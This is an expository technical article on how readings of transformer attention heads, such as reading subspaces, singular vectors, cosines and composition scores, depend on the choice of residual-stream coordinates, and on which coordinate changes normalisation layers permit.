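# How readings of attention weights depend on coordinates, and whether attention heads share an inner product

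## What does an attention head compute, and where does an inner product enter?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of d numbers for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at a particular token and layer is called an activation. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes one weight for that token and one for each earlier token, then adds information from these tokens to the current token's residual stream in proportion to the weights.

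Researchers often try to interpret a trained model's attention heads from their weight matrices alone, asking which part of the residual stream a head reads from, what its strongest direction is, or how much it overlaps with another head. The answers usually depend on lengths and angles, which require an inner product. Researchers nearly always use the ordinary dot product of the coordinates in the model file, but the head computes its scores without any inner product on the residual stream. Some readings therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on the head.

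### The score as a bilinear form

An attention head scores a token with activation x against an earlier token with activation y. It does this with two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, each with n rows and d columns, where n is the head dimension and d is the length of an activation. The head multiplies x by W_Q to get a query and y by W_K to get a key, both lists of n numbers. The pair's score is the dot product of the query and key, divided by √n. The softmax then exponentiates the scores of all candidate tokens and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that researchers often use as a test case, d is 768, n is 64, and each of the 12 layers has 12 heads (O'Desky 2026, *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*).

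Leaving out the factor √n and multiplying out the dot product gives

(W_Q x)^T (W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T W_K y = x^T B y, with B = W_Q^T W_K.

The d by d matrix B is the query-key form. It is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis of small transformers on this product, which they call the QK matrix, and on a companion W_O W_V, the OV matrix. The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from there. Later interpretability researchers adopted both names. Papers that write activations as rows have W_Q W_K^T instead, and O'Desky puts the key first, which gives the transpose of B.

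In GPT-2 small, B has about 590,000 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because every score is computed from a query and a key of 64 numbers each. Molina (2023) points out in *Traveling Words* that because W_Q has only n rows, it sends a subspace of at least d − n dimensions (704 in GPT-2 small) to zero, and that a token whose activation lies in this ignored subspace attends to all keys equally. W_K also has an ignored subspace.

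Many models, including GPT-2, also add constant vectors b_Q and b_K to the queries and keys. The score then gains the terms x^T W_Q^T b_K, b_Q^T W_K y and b_Q^T b_K. The first and last don't depend on y, so they add the same amount to every source token's score, and the softmax cancels them. As Molina points out, only b_Q^T W_K y remains. It raises or lowers a source token's score regardless of the query. Elhage and colleagues absorb biases into the weights by giving the activations an extra coordinate that always equals one, which restores the form x^T B y.

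### Many weight matrices, one form

The attention pattern depends on W_Q and W_K only through B, and many pairs of matrices give the same B. Choose any invertible n by n matrix L, and replace W_Q by L W_Q and W_K by L^(-T) W_K, where L^(-T) is the inverse of the transpose. Then

(L W_Q)^T L^(-T) W_K = W_Q^T L^T L^(-T) W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, a 2026 paper on combining separately trained models, states this head-space freedom in row-vector form. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends it to biases, which change along with the weights. In GPT-2 small, each head's L has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which can be adjusted without affecting the head's scores.

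When W_Q and W_K both have full rank n, the rule above gives every pair of matrices with the same B, by an argument derived here. Suppose W_Q' and W_K' also give B. The column space of B equals the row space of W_Q and, for the same reason, the row space of W_Q', so W_Q' = L W_Q for some invertible L. Substituting this into the equation for B gives W_Q^T L^T W_K' = W_Q^T W_K. Since W_Q^T sends no nonzero vector to zero, L^T W_K' = W_K, which is the rule above. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) has a theorem that the QK and OV products of the heads characterise a whole attention layer up to the order of the heads, under conditions that include no two heads having the same product. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the two products as the canonical description of a head.

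Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many newer models use, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on token position. A change of coordinates L must then be compatible with these rotations to leave the attention scores unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant still preserves the scores.

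The dot product of query and key is not the inner product that a reading of the head needs, because it belongs to the n-dimensional head space and pairs a query with a key. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves the model's computation unchanged but quadruples the dot product of two queries. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses this rescaling to show that no fixed inner product on queries, or on keys, is invariant under the head-space freedom.

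B cannot serve as an inner product on the residual stream either. An inner product gives every nonzero vector a positive product with itself, but B gives zero for any vector in an ignored subspace and negative values for some others. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads from fourteen models and found that the symmetric part of B, which determines x^T B x, always has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues. He proves that, when n is at most half of d, the way a head computes its scores guarantees this for all but exceptional weights, so it is not a result of training.

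### Activations and readouts

Activations are vectors, so they can be added and scaled. A readout is a linear function that maps an activation x to a number, w^T x, by multiplying each coordinate by a coefficient and adding the results. Each row of W_Q is a readout. So is the weight vector of a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Computers store both activations and readouts as d numbers, so the two are easy to confuse.

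A vector is like a shopping basket, and a readout is like a price list. The basket lists quantities, the price list gives prices per unit, and together they determine a total. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the quantities by 1,000 and divides the prices by 1,000, so the total stays the same. But which basket corresponds to a given price list would depend on the units. Yao and colleagues prove the general result that, in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule for turning readouts into vectors is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates. Matching readouts to vectors therefore requires extra structure, such as an inner product.

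Computing a score does not require such a match. For a fixed source token y, the list By is a readout on the activation x of the attending token, and for a fixed x, B^T x is a readout on y. The difficulty arises when someone asks which direction in activation space a row of W_Q represents.

### What an inner product adds

An inner product on the residual stream is given by a symmetric positive definite matrix M, where positive definite means that x^T M x > 0 for every nonzero x. The inner product of two activations x and y is x^T M y, the length of x is the square root of x^T M x, and x and y are orthogonal when x^T M y = 0. The ordinary dot product is the case M = I, the identity matrix.

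Given M, each readout w corresponds to exactly one vector v such that v^T M x = w^T x for every x, namely v = M^(-1) w. If M = I, v and w have the same entries, so the conversion doesn't appear in the code. For M = diag(1, 4), the readout (1, 1) corresponds to the vector (1, 1/4).

The singular value decomposition (SVD) also depends on this choice. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of strength,

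B = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … > 0,

where the u_i have unit length and are orthogonal to one another, and likewise the v_i. For a head of GPT-2 small the sum has at most 64 terms. Analysts like the SVD because it ranks a head's directions and lets them keep the strongest few. "Unit length" and "orthogonal" here refer to the dot product, so the standard SVD has M = I built into its definition.

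The transformer does compute lengths in the normalisation layer that rescales each activation before a head reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In Molina's geometric description, the first two steps place every activation on a sphere of radius √d, the gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts its centre. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, also has gains but does not subtract the mean, and it divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in LayerNorm except the division can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices. The x and y in the score then stand for activations after the division, and B includes the gains. The division still uses the dot product, which, together with the gains, limits the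 changes of coordinates possible in a real model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if distinct gains stay as separate parameters, the only permissible rotations and reflections are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

### Changing coordinates

If we ignore normalisation, the choice of coordinates for the residual stream is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same point for any invertible change of coordinates in an idealised residual network. Training can still give particular coordinates special significance. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this happens in practice and tentatively attributes it to the Adam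 optimizer, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible d by d matrix. To keep the computation the same, we multiply each matrix that reads from the residual stream by A^(-1) on the right, so W_Q becomes W_Q A^(-1), and we multiply each matrix that writes to it by A on the left. The rules for the other objects follow.

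| Object | Before | After | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | x | Ax | |
| Readout | w | A^(-T) w | the number w^T x |
| Query-key form | B | A^(-T) B A^(-1) | the score x^T B y |
| Inner product | M | A^(-T) M A^(-1) | the product x^T M y |

The readout rule holds because (A^(-T) w)^T Ax = w^T A^(-1) A x = w^T x. Similarly, a language model's output probability for a token depends on the dot product of a context vector and a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the token vectors by A and the context vectors by A^(-T), which leaves their dot product unchanged.

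B and M transform by the same rule because both take two activations and return a number. The vector M^(-1) w also transforms correctly, since the new inner product and the new readout give A M^(-1) A^T A^(-T) w = A M^(-1) w, which is the old vector in new coordinates. This fails in general if an analyst sets M = I both before and after the change. The matrix L of the head-space freedom acts inside one head and leaves B unchanged, whereas A acts on the stream that all heads share and changes the entries of every B.

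As a toy example, let d = 2 and n = 1, with W_Q = (1, 2) and W_K = (3, 1). Then B = [3 1; 6 2], where the semicolon separates the rows. For x = (1, 1) and y = (2, 1), the query is 3, the key is 7 and the score is 21. Now change coordinates with A = [1 1; 0 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; 0 1]. The activations become Ax = (2, 1) and Ay = (3, 1), the weights become W_Q A^(-1) = (1, 1) and W_K A^(-1) = (3, −2), and the form becomes A^(-T) B A^(-1) = [3 −2; 3 −2]. The query is 2 + 1 = 3 and the key is 9 − 2 = 7, so the score is still 21.

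The dot product of the two activations, however, has changed from 3 to 7, while the transformed inner product, A^(-T) A^(-1) = [1 −1; −1 2], still gives 3. If we use the dot product each time, the angle between the query and key readouts widens from 45 to about 79 degrees, and the only nonzero singular value of B falls from about 7.1 to 5.1. Someone who compared the two weight files by these measures would conclude that the heads were different.

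Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raised the broader problem of how to make sense of cosine similarity and projection in a model's representation space. For attention heads, this problem comes down to two questions. The first is which readings of B need an M and which hold in any coordinates. The second is whether the heads of a trained model, which all read from the same residual stream, share an M, or whether the dot product is only a convention that analysts adopt.

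## Why does the subspace a head reads from depend on the coordinates?

A head's W_Q determines n readouts and a subspace that the head ignores. It doesn't determine which subspace the head reads from, because turning the readouts into directions takes an inner product. Interpretability researchers nevertheless often describe a head as reading from a subspace of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues, for example, write that W_Q, W_K and W_V determine the subspaces a head reads from, and that heads can easily avoid interfering with one another because these subspaces are small.

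### From readouts to directions

The argument, derived here, starts with the vectors that a head's query weights send to zero. If W_Q k = 0, adding k to a token's activation doesn't change its query, so it doesn't change where that token attends. This holds in any coordinates, because a change of coordinates A turns k into Ak and W_Q into W_Q A^(-1), and (W_Q A^(-1))(Ak) = W_Q k = 0.

When W_Q has full rank, the ignored subspace has d − n dimensions, which leaves n dimensions for the head to respond to. Analysts take these to be the directions perpendicular to the ignored subspace. Under an inner product M, a vector r is perpendicular to that subspace when r^T M k = 0 for every ignored k, which means that the readout Mr is zero on the whole subspace. The only such readouts are linear combinations of the rows of W_Q. The vectors M^(-1) w, where w runs over those rows, therefore span the reading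 subspace.

The reading subspace depends on M, but the ignored subspace doesn't. With M = I, the reading subspace is the span of the rows of W_Q.

When n = 1, we can picture the queries as a contour map, where all points on a line have the same query. The ignored directions run along the lines, and the reading direction is perpendicular to them. If we skew the map, the lines still connect points with equal queries, but the old reading direction is generally no longer perpendicular to them.

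For example, let d = 2 and W_Q = (1, 0), so the query is x1. The head ignores (0, 1), and under the dot product it reads from (1, 0). Now change coordinates with the shear x' = (x1 + x2, x2). The compensated weights are W_Q A^(-1) = (1, −1), and the query is still x1' − x2' = x1. The head also ignores the same vector as before, which is (1, 1) in the new coordinates. But under the dot product of the new coordinates, it reads from (1, −1), which is (2, −1) in the old coordinates, about 27 degrees away from (1, 0).

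The formula gives the same answer without changing coordinates. The new dot product corresponds to M = A^T A = [1 1; 1 2] in the old coordinates, and M^(-1) applied to the readout (1, 0) is (2, −1).

The choice of coordinates matters when someone edits activations. Suppose a researcher wants to keep only the part of x = (3, 1) that the head reads. Projecting with the dot product of the old coordinates gives (3, 0), while using that of the new coordinates gives (3, −1.5), written in the old coordinates. Both give the query 3, so this head behaves the same either way. But a second head with the readout (0, 1) gets 0 from the first edited activation and −1.5 from the second. The edits therefore have different side effects, and the first head's weights give no reason to prefer either one.

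The weights hardly constrain the reading subspace. Any n-dimensional subspace that shares only the zero vector with the ignored subspace is the reading subspace for some inner product M. To construct M, we combine a basis of each subspace and choose the inner product that makes the combined basis orthonormal. The chosen subspace is then perpendicular to the ignored one, which makes it the reading subspace. In GPT-2 small, almost every 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream qualifies.

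### The strongest direction and the angle between heads

The singular value decomposition ranks a head's directions by strength, and this ranking also changes with the coordinates. Let B = diag(2, 1), so that the score is 2x1y1 + x2y2 and the first coordinate is the strongest direction. If we measure the second coordinate in units three times as large, then A = diag(1, 1/3) and the form becomes A^(-T) B A^(-1) = diag(2, 9), so the second coordinate is now the strongest. In the original coordinates, an analyst who keeps only the leading term would approximate the score by 2x1y1 before the change and by x2y2 after it. If A = diag(√2, 1) instead, B becomes the identity matrix and no direction is strongest.

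In these examples the two directions stay the same and only their strengths change. The shear from the previous example changes the directions too. It turns diag(2, 1) into [2 −2; −2 3], which has singular values of about 4.56 and 0.44. In the old coordinates, the leading term of the new decomposition is about 1.73 (x1 − 0.28x2)(y1 − 0.28y2), which mixes the two coordinates. The two terms still add up to 2x1y1 + x2y2. Every change of coordinates preserves this sum, but how it splits into ranked terms depends on M.

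The angles between heads' readouts also depend on the coordinates. Suppose one head has the readout (1, 0) and another has (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart under the dot product. In the coordinates x' = (x1, x1 + x2), these readouts become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. We can make any set of linearly independent readouts orthogonal in the same way, by using their values as new coordinates.

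Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads with 64 query readouts each, or 768 in total, which equals d. If these readouts are linearly independent, there are coordinates in which the 12 heads read their queries from 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces. Ignoring normalisation, the model computes the same thing in these coordinates as in the stored ones, where the subspaces may overlap heavily. We therefore can't learn anything about a layer's function from the angles between its heads' query subspaces unless there is a reason to prefer one inner product.

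### Why the value-output matrix behaves differently

The product W_O W_V takes the activation of a source token and returns the vector that the head adds to the residual stream of the attending token. Both are activations, so the matrix changes by a different rule from B:

W_O W_V becomes A W_O W_V A^(-1), while B becomes A^(-T) B A^(-1).

Changing coordinates by A doesn't change the eigenvalues of W_O W_V. If W_O W_V v = λv, then A W_O W_V A^(-1) (Av) = λ(Av), so the eigenvector transforms in the same way as the activations. The equation Bv = λv depends on the coordinates because it equates Bv, a readout, with a multiple of the activation v. If W_O W_V and B are both diag(2, 1) and A = diag(1, 1/3), W_O W_V remains diag(2, 1), but B becomes diag(2, 9).

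The singular values of the value-output matrix still depend on the coordinates. The shear turns diag(2, 1) into [2 −1; 0 1]. The eigenvalues are still 2 and 1, but the singular values change from 2 and 1 to about 2.29 and 0.87.

We can apply this rule to several of the readings that Elhage and colleagues proposed. They observed that some heads attend mainly to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V, and they suggested that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. This evidence is the same in any coordinates. They also suspected that some neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, delete information, because the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights was very negative. The input weights are a readout and the output weights are an activation, so their product, including its sign, is the same in any coordinates. But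 the cosine also divides this product by the lengths of the two weight vectors, so how negative it is depends on M.

Elhage and colleagues tested for copying with the eigenvalues of a larger matrix, W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E turns tokens into activations and W_U turns activations into output scores for tokens. This matrix maps tokens to tokens, so A cancels out. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to copy. They warn, for a reason unrelated to coordinates, that positive eigenvalues aren't proof of copying, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

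A change of coordinates also preserves the rank of B and the signature of its symmetric part, which is the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. O'Desky notes that whether the positive and negative eigenvalues match in size depends on the inner product. He sorts heads into types using a summary he calls a "profile", and claims only that rotations, reflections and positive scaling leave it unchanged. An analyst who wants eigenvalues that, like those of W_O W_V, don't depend on the coordinates can choose an inner product M and use the eigenvalues of M^(-1) B, which maps activations to activations.

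### Readings built from scores

B always gives the same score for the same pair of activations, so readings made only of scores need no inner product. For tokens, the scores form the matrix W_E^T B W_E, with one row per attending token and one column per source token. After a change of coordinates, W_E becomes A W_E, and the product is

(A W_E)^T A^(-T) B A^(-1) (A W_E) = W_E^T B W_E.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) analysed this matrix in a one-layer model with eight tokens and two heads. The input contains two names and then repeats one of them, and the model has to predict the other. In one head, Adhikari found an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and interpreted it as strong suppression of attention. Unlike an eigenvalue of B, this eigenvalue doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. It does depend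 on treating each token as a separate axis of unit length, which is a choice about the vocabulary. The method is most direct in the first layer, because later heads read activations that earlier layers have altered.

The same approach works for features already available as activation vectors. If f and g are two such vectors, f^T B g is the score of one against the other, and it doesn't change when f, g and B all transform together. Subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another can give such a vector without an inner product. A probe's weights are a readout, so using them as f would reintroduce M.

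Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of feature vectors and reconstruct activations as sparse combinations of them, depend partly on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that the autoencoder's weights can absorb any invertible change of coordinates without altering how strongly each feature is active, so scores between the features of a given dictionary stay the same. But the training loss uses the ordinary squared length of the reconstruction error, and only rotations and reflections preserve that length for every error. An autoencoder trained afresh in the new coordinates might therefore learn a different dictionary.

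Scores can sometimes replace a geometric measure altogether. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity to other keys in the same head. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they object to explaining it by cosines, because the head-space freedom can change cosines without changing the model. They suggest measuring how much a score would change if one key replaced another. They define the squared distance between keys k1 and k2 as the average of (q^T (k1 − k2))^2 over the queries q that actually occur. This distance stays the same when a head-space change alters queries and keys in opposite ways. It equals a multiple of the ordinary squared distance if the queries have the same mean square in every direction and no correlations between directions.

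### Composition scores

A head can also read what a head in an earlier layer has written. In K-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys. If B is the later head's query-key form and W_O W_V belongs to the earlier head, then x^T B W_O W_V y is the later head's score of x against what the earlier head extracts from y. The product B W_O W_V makes sense in any coordinates, because the factor A^(-1) on the right of B cancels the factor A on the left of W_O W_V.

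To measure the strength of this interaction, Elhage and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of the two matrices. These norms depend on the coordinates. In a two-dimensional example derived here, let B = diag(2, 1) and W_O W_V = diag(1, 0). The product is diag(2, 0), and the composition score is 2/√5, or about 0.89. After the change of coordinates A = diag(1, 1/3), B becomes diag(2, 9), while W_O W_V and the product are unchanged. The score falls to 2/√85, or about 0.22, although the earlier head affects the later one exactly as much as before.

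Elhage and colleagues also subtract the composition score expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The result still depends on the coordinates, because a random matrix whose entries are independent and have equal variance in one coordinate system generally doesn't have those properties in another. Only a composition score of zero, before the subtraction, holds in all coordinates. It means that the matrix product is zero, so nothing the earlier head writes affects the later head through this path.

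A composition score can be a good way to find candidate heads even if its size has no coordinate-free meaning. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used the score to find induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. It then checked this behaviour directly by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens and seeing where the heads attended. The attention weights in this test depend only on attention scores, which don't change with the choice of coordinates.

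### How much can geometry change while predictions stay the same?

The algebra shows that cosines can change, but it doesn't give the size of the change in a trained network. Cain (2026) measured this in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* by multiplying a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the final classifier's weights by the inverse of that matrix. The two networks, neither of them a transformer, were a small multilayer perceptron trained on the Digits dataset of handwritten digits and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

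| Measurement | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that stayed the same | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute change in cosine similarity between activations | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Mean overlap of the ten nearest neighbours before and after (Jaccard) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The Jaccard overlap of 0.72 on Digits corresponds to replacing about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours, or 16%, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain concludes. Jaccard overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined, so replacing one neighbour in ten already lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82.

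The size of the effect depends on the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. Cain varied this number in the CIFAR-10 network and found that cosines did not change at 1, but changed by a mean of about 0.08 at 20, where the nearest neighbour was different for about 37% of the images. A condition number of 20 isn't extreme, since whitening the activations on Digits, whose covariance had eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, would take a matrix with a condition number of nearly 50.

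However, Cain chose these matrices rather than obtaining them from training. The experiments therefore measure how sensitive cosines are to a change of coordinates, not how much the coordinates of separately trained networks differ. Cain also altered only one hidden layer, just before a linear classifier, where any invertible matrix can be used. Cain acknowledges that a transformer's residual connections and normalisation layers may restrict which matrices can be used.

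### Stating what a claim depends on

Some readings hold under every change of coordinates and others under only a few, so Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a representation should specify the kind of object it concerns, the procedure that produces the object, the property it asserts, and the changes of coordinates it permits. The procedure matters because two procedures can produce the same kind of object but permit different changes. For example, subtracting two averages and principal component analysis both return a direction, but principal component analysis needs an inner product to rank directions by variance.

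Yao and colleagues impose two conditions. The first, consistency, requires that changing coordinates and then running the procedure give the same object as running the procedure and then converting the result, and that the asserted property hold in both cases or in neither. The second requires that if the model's architecture allows a change of internal coordinates that preserves the function the model computes, a claim about that function must permit the change too.

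In the usual account, a head reads from S, the subspace of activations spanned by the rows of W_Q. After a change of coordinates A, the rows of the new W_Q span A^(-T) S, but converting S itself gives AS. The first condition requires these two subspaces to be equal. They are equal for every S only if A^T A is a multiple of the identity, which makes A a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. The ignored subspace meets the condition for every invertible A.

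Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest family of coordinate changes that doesn't affect each one. These measurements include principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces, and Grassmann distances, which combine those angles into one number. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two sets of activations for the same inputs. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible.

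| Changes permitted | Quantities that survive | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact rank and span of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; dimension of an intersection; CCA | Linear relations |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Cosines, angles and orthogonality; principal angles; Grassmann distances; leading principal subspace; effective rank; rank above a relative threshold; intrinsic dimension; linear CKA; agreement between nearest neighbours | An inner product, up to scale |
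| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Norms and distances; size of an intervention; rank above an absolute threshold; Procrustes distance; reconstruction loss | An inner product with a fixed scale |
| Reordering a dictionary's features or flipping their signs | Sparsity penalty on individual features | Individual axes |

Most measures of how much two heads overlap are in the second row. Yao and colleagues approve of comparing heads by the row spaces of their weight matrices, because changing coordinates in the head space leaves these row spaces unchanged. But the angle between two row spaces still depends on the inner product of the residual stream. Without an inner product, we can still tell whether the spaces intersect, and in how many dimensions.

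An analysis with several steps is usually limited to the coordinate changes that its most restrictive step allows. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, which discards the weaker singular directions of two sets of activations and then applies CCA. CCA alone is unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates, but the singular value decomposition depends on an inner product, so the choice of directions to discard does too. The same problem arises when an analyst keeps the ten strongest singular directions of each head and then checks only whether the resulting subspaces intersect.

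### Objections

One objection is that this framework only renames assumptions researchers already make. Park and colleagues, for example, openly choose an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Yao and colleagues reply that an explicit choice gives people something definite to disagree about. Critics of such orthogonality results argue that near-orthogonality can arise by default in high dimensions and that whitening can induce it, so the dispute is then about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

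A more serious objection is that training returns one set of weights. The angles in those weights are facts about the model people actually use, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that these facts are about the weights together with the process that produced them. Before attributing such a fact to anything more general, a researcher has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

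This reply seems right, though the dot product could still matter. Park and colleagues point out that, at a model's output layer, the training objective depends on the representations only through the predicted probabilities. A compensated change of coordinates preserves these probabilities, so the objective cannot favour one inner product over another. The optimiser and the random initial weights still could, because both operate on particular coordinates. If an angle between two heads recurred across many runs, that would be evidence of a regularity in training, but it would not show that the angle affects what the heads compute. The runs might all share an optimiser and a way of choosing initial weights that produce the same angle.

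Yao and colleagues argue that if the architecture allows other coordinate changes, an analyst isn't free to avoid the problem by permitting only rotations and reflections. This settles the matter for queries and keys, because the changes allowed in head space include some that distort angles. But those changes don't affect the residual stream, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out any claim about angles there. Whether the angle between two heads' readouts can be a property of the model's function therefore depends on which matrices A a real transformer permits, given its normalisation layers.

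## Which changes of coordinates does a real transformer allow?

A transformer without normalisation layers allows any invertible change of coordinates A, if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is adjusted to compensate. For example, the token embeddings W_E become A W_E, and the output matrix W_U becomes W_U A^(-1).

All layers must use the same A, because the skip connection carries x past each layer unchanged. Some models, including GPT-2, also store one matrix for both the embeddings and the output, so that W_U = W_E^T. After the change of coordinates, the output matrix is W_E^T A^(-1), while the transpose of the new embeddings is W_E^T A^T. If the embeddings span the whole stream, these two are equal only when A is a rotation or reflection. Storing two separate matrices removes this restriction without changing the function the model computes. Normalisation restricts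 A more seriously because it is part of that function.

### Dividing by the length

RMSNorm without its gains is N(x) = √d x/|x|, where |x| is the Euclidean length. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that rescaling the input doesn't change the output, so A can always include a uniform scaling. We derive below what else A can be.

The matrices that read the normalised vector can compensate for A only if N(Ax) = A'N(x) for some fixed matrix A'. Writing this out and multiplying by |Ax| A'^(-1) gives

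A'^(-1) A x = (|Ax| / |x|) x.

Every x is therefore an eigenvector of A'^(-1) A, so that matrix must be a multiple c of the identity. Then |Ax| = c|x| for every x, so A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. For d = 768, A still has about 295,000 free parameters, but it preserves angles whatever their values.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call this freedom computational invariance and use it to shrink models. They rotate the stream onto the principal axes of its activations and delete the axes with the least variance. With up to 25% of the parameters removed, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks it had not been trained for. They had planned to use one rotation throughout, but the activations of different blocks were not aligned, so they chose a separate rotation for each block. Each skip connection then needs an extra matrix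 that converts one block's coordinates to the next's and can't be merged into the existing weights.

Anthropic tested the invariance on a model whose normalisation had a single scale parameter instead of separate gains. Rotating all the trained model's matrices changed its loss of about 3.02 nats by much less than a new random seed did.

The restriction to rotations assumes that the normaliser is unchanged. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a scheme for collaborative training, allows other invertible matrices by adding a compensating matrix to the length computation. In the notation used here, the new normaliser divides by the length of A^(-1)x', where x' = Ax. The square of that length is x'^T A^(-T) A^(-1) x', which is the old dot product transformed by the rule for M. RMSNorm therefore contains an inner product, and without the compensating matrix it allows only changes that keep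 the matrix of this inner product equal to the identity, up to scale.

### Gains and centring

The query is W_Q G N(x), where G is the diagonal matrix of RMSNorm's gains. Replacing W_Q with W_Q G folds the gains into the weights, and the argument above then applies unchanged. For this reason, *QuaRot* (2024) folds in the gains before rotating a model so that it can run in 4-bit arithmetic.

Suppose instead that the gains stay separate and the normalised vector must rotate with the stream. A rotation Q then turns G into Q G Q^T, which must be diagonal for the model to store it as one gain per coordinate. If all the gains differ, this leaves only the reorderings and sign flips mentioned in the first section. Two coordinates could still rotate into each other if their gains matched in every layer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* checked five public models and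 found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair that was tied in every layer.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. An allowed rotation must either leave that direction unchanged or reverse it. If each coordinate has its own gain, the only allowed changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of the entire vector. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, flipping the signs of individual coordinates changed the output scores by 105.8, whereas allowed changes in seven other models shifted theirs by at most 0.00013.

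Centring also lets A change an activation's mean arbitrarily, because adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the activation doesn't affect what later layers read. RMSNorm doesn't centre, so it doesn't allow this. In a LayerNorm model, A can therefore change cosines between raw activations without changing the function, but not those between centred activations.

Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the special direction by moving the centring into the weights. They subtract the mean from the embeddings and from everything the layers add to the residual stream, so the stream always has mean zero and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

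| Normalisation | Changes A that preserve the function, apart from uniform scaling and changes to the mean under LayerNorm |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights | Rotations and reflections |
| RMSNorm, distinct gains kept separate | Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs |
| LayerNorm, distinct gains kept separate | Reordering coordinates and flipping all signs together |
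| LayerNorm rewritten as RMSNorm, gains folded | Rotations and reflections |

Folding the gains into the weights changes the singular value decomposition but not the scores. In an example derived here, two heads in different layers have the same stored weights, W_Q^T W_K = [2 1; 1 2]. The singular values are 3 and 1, and the strongest direction is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the first axis. If the gains are (1, 2) in one layer and (2, 1) in the other, the folded forms G W_Q^T W_K G are [2 2; 2 8] and [8 2; 2 2]. Both have singular values of about 8.6 and 1.4, but their strongest directions are 73 and 17 degrees from the first axis. These directions are 56 degrees apart, yet an analyst who left out the gains would call the heads identical.

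The folded forms are the right ones to compare across layers because they act on the stream after the division but before the gains, so their coordinates mean the same thing in every layer. The stored forms act on vectors that each layer has already scaled by its own gains. Decomposing a stored form is therefore equivalent to choosing M = G² on the stream, with a different G in each layer.

### Replacing the query matrix by the identity

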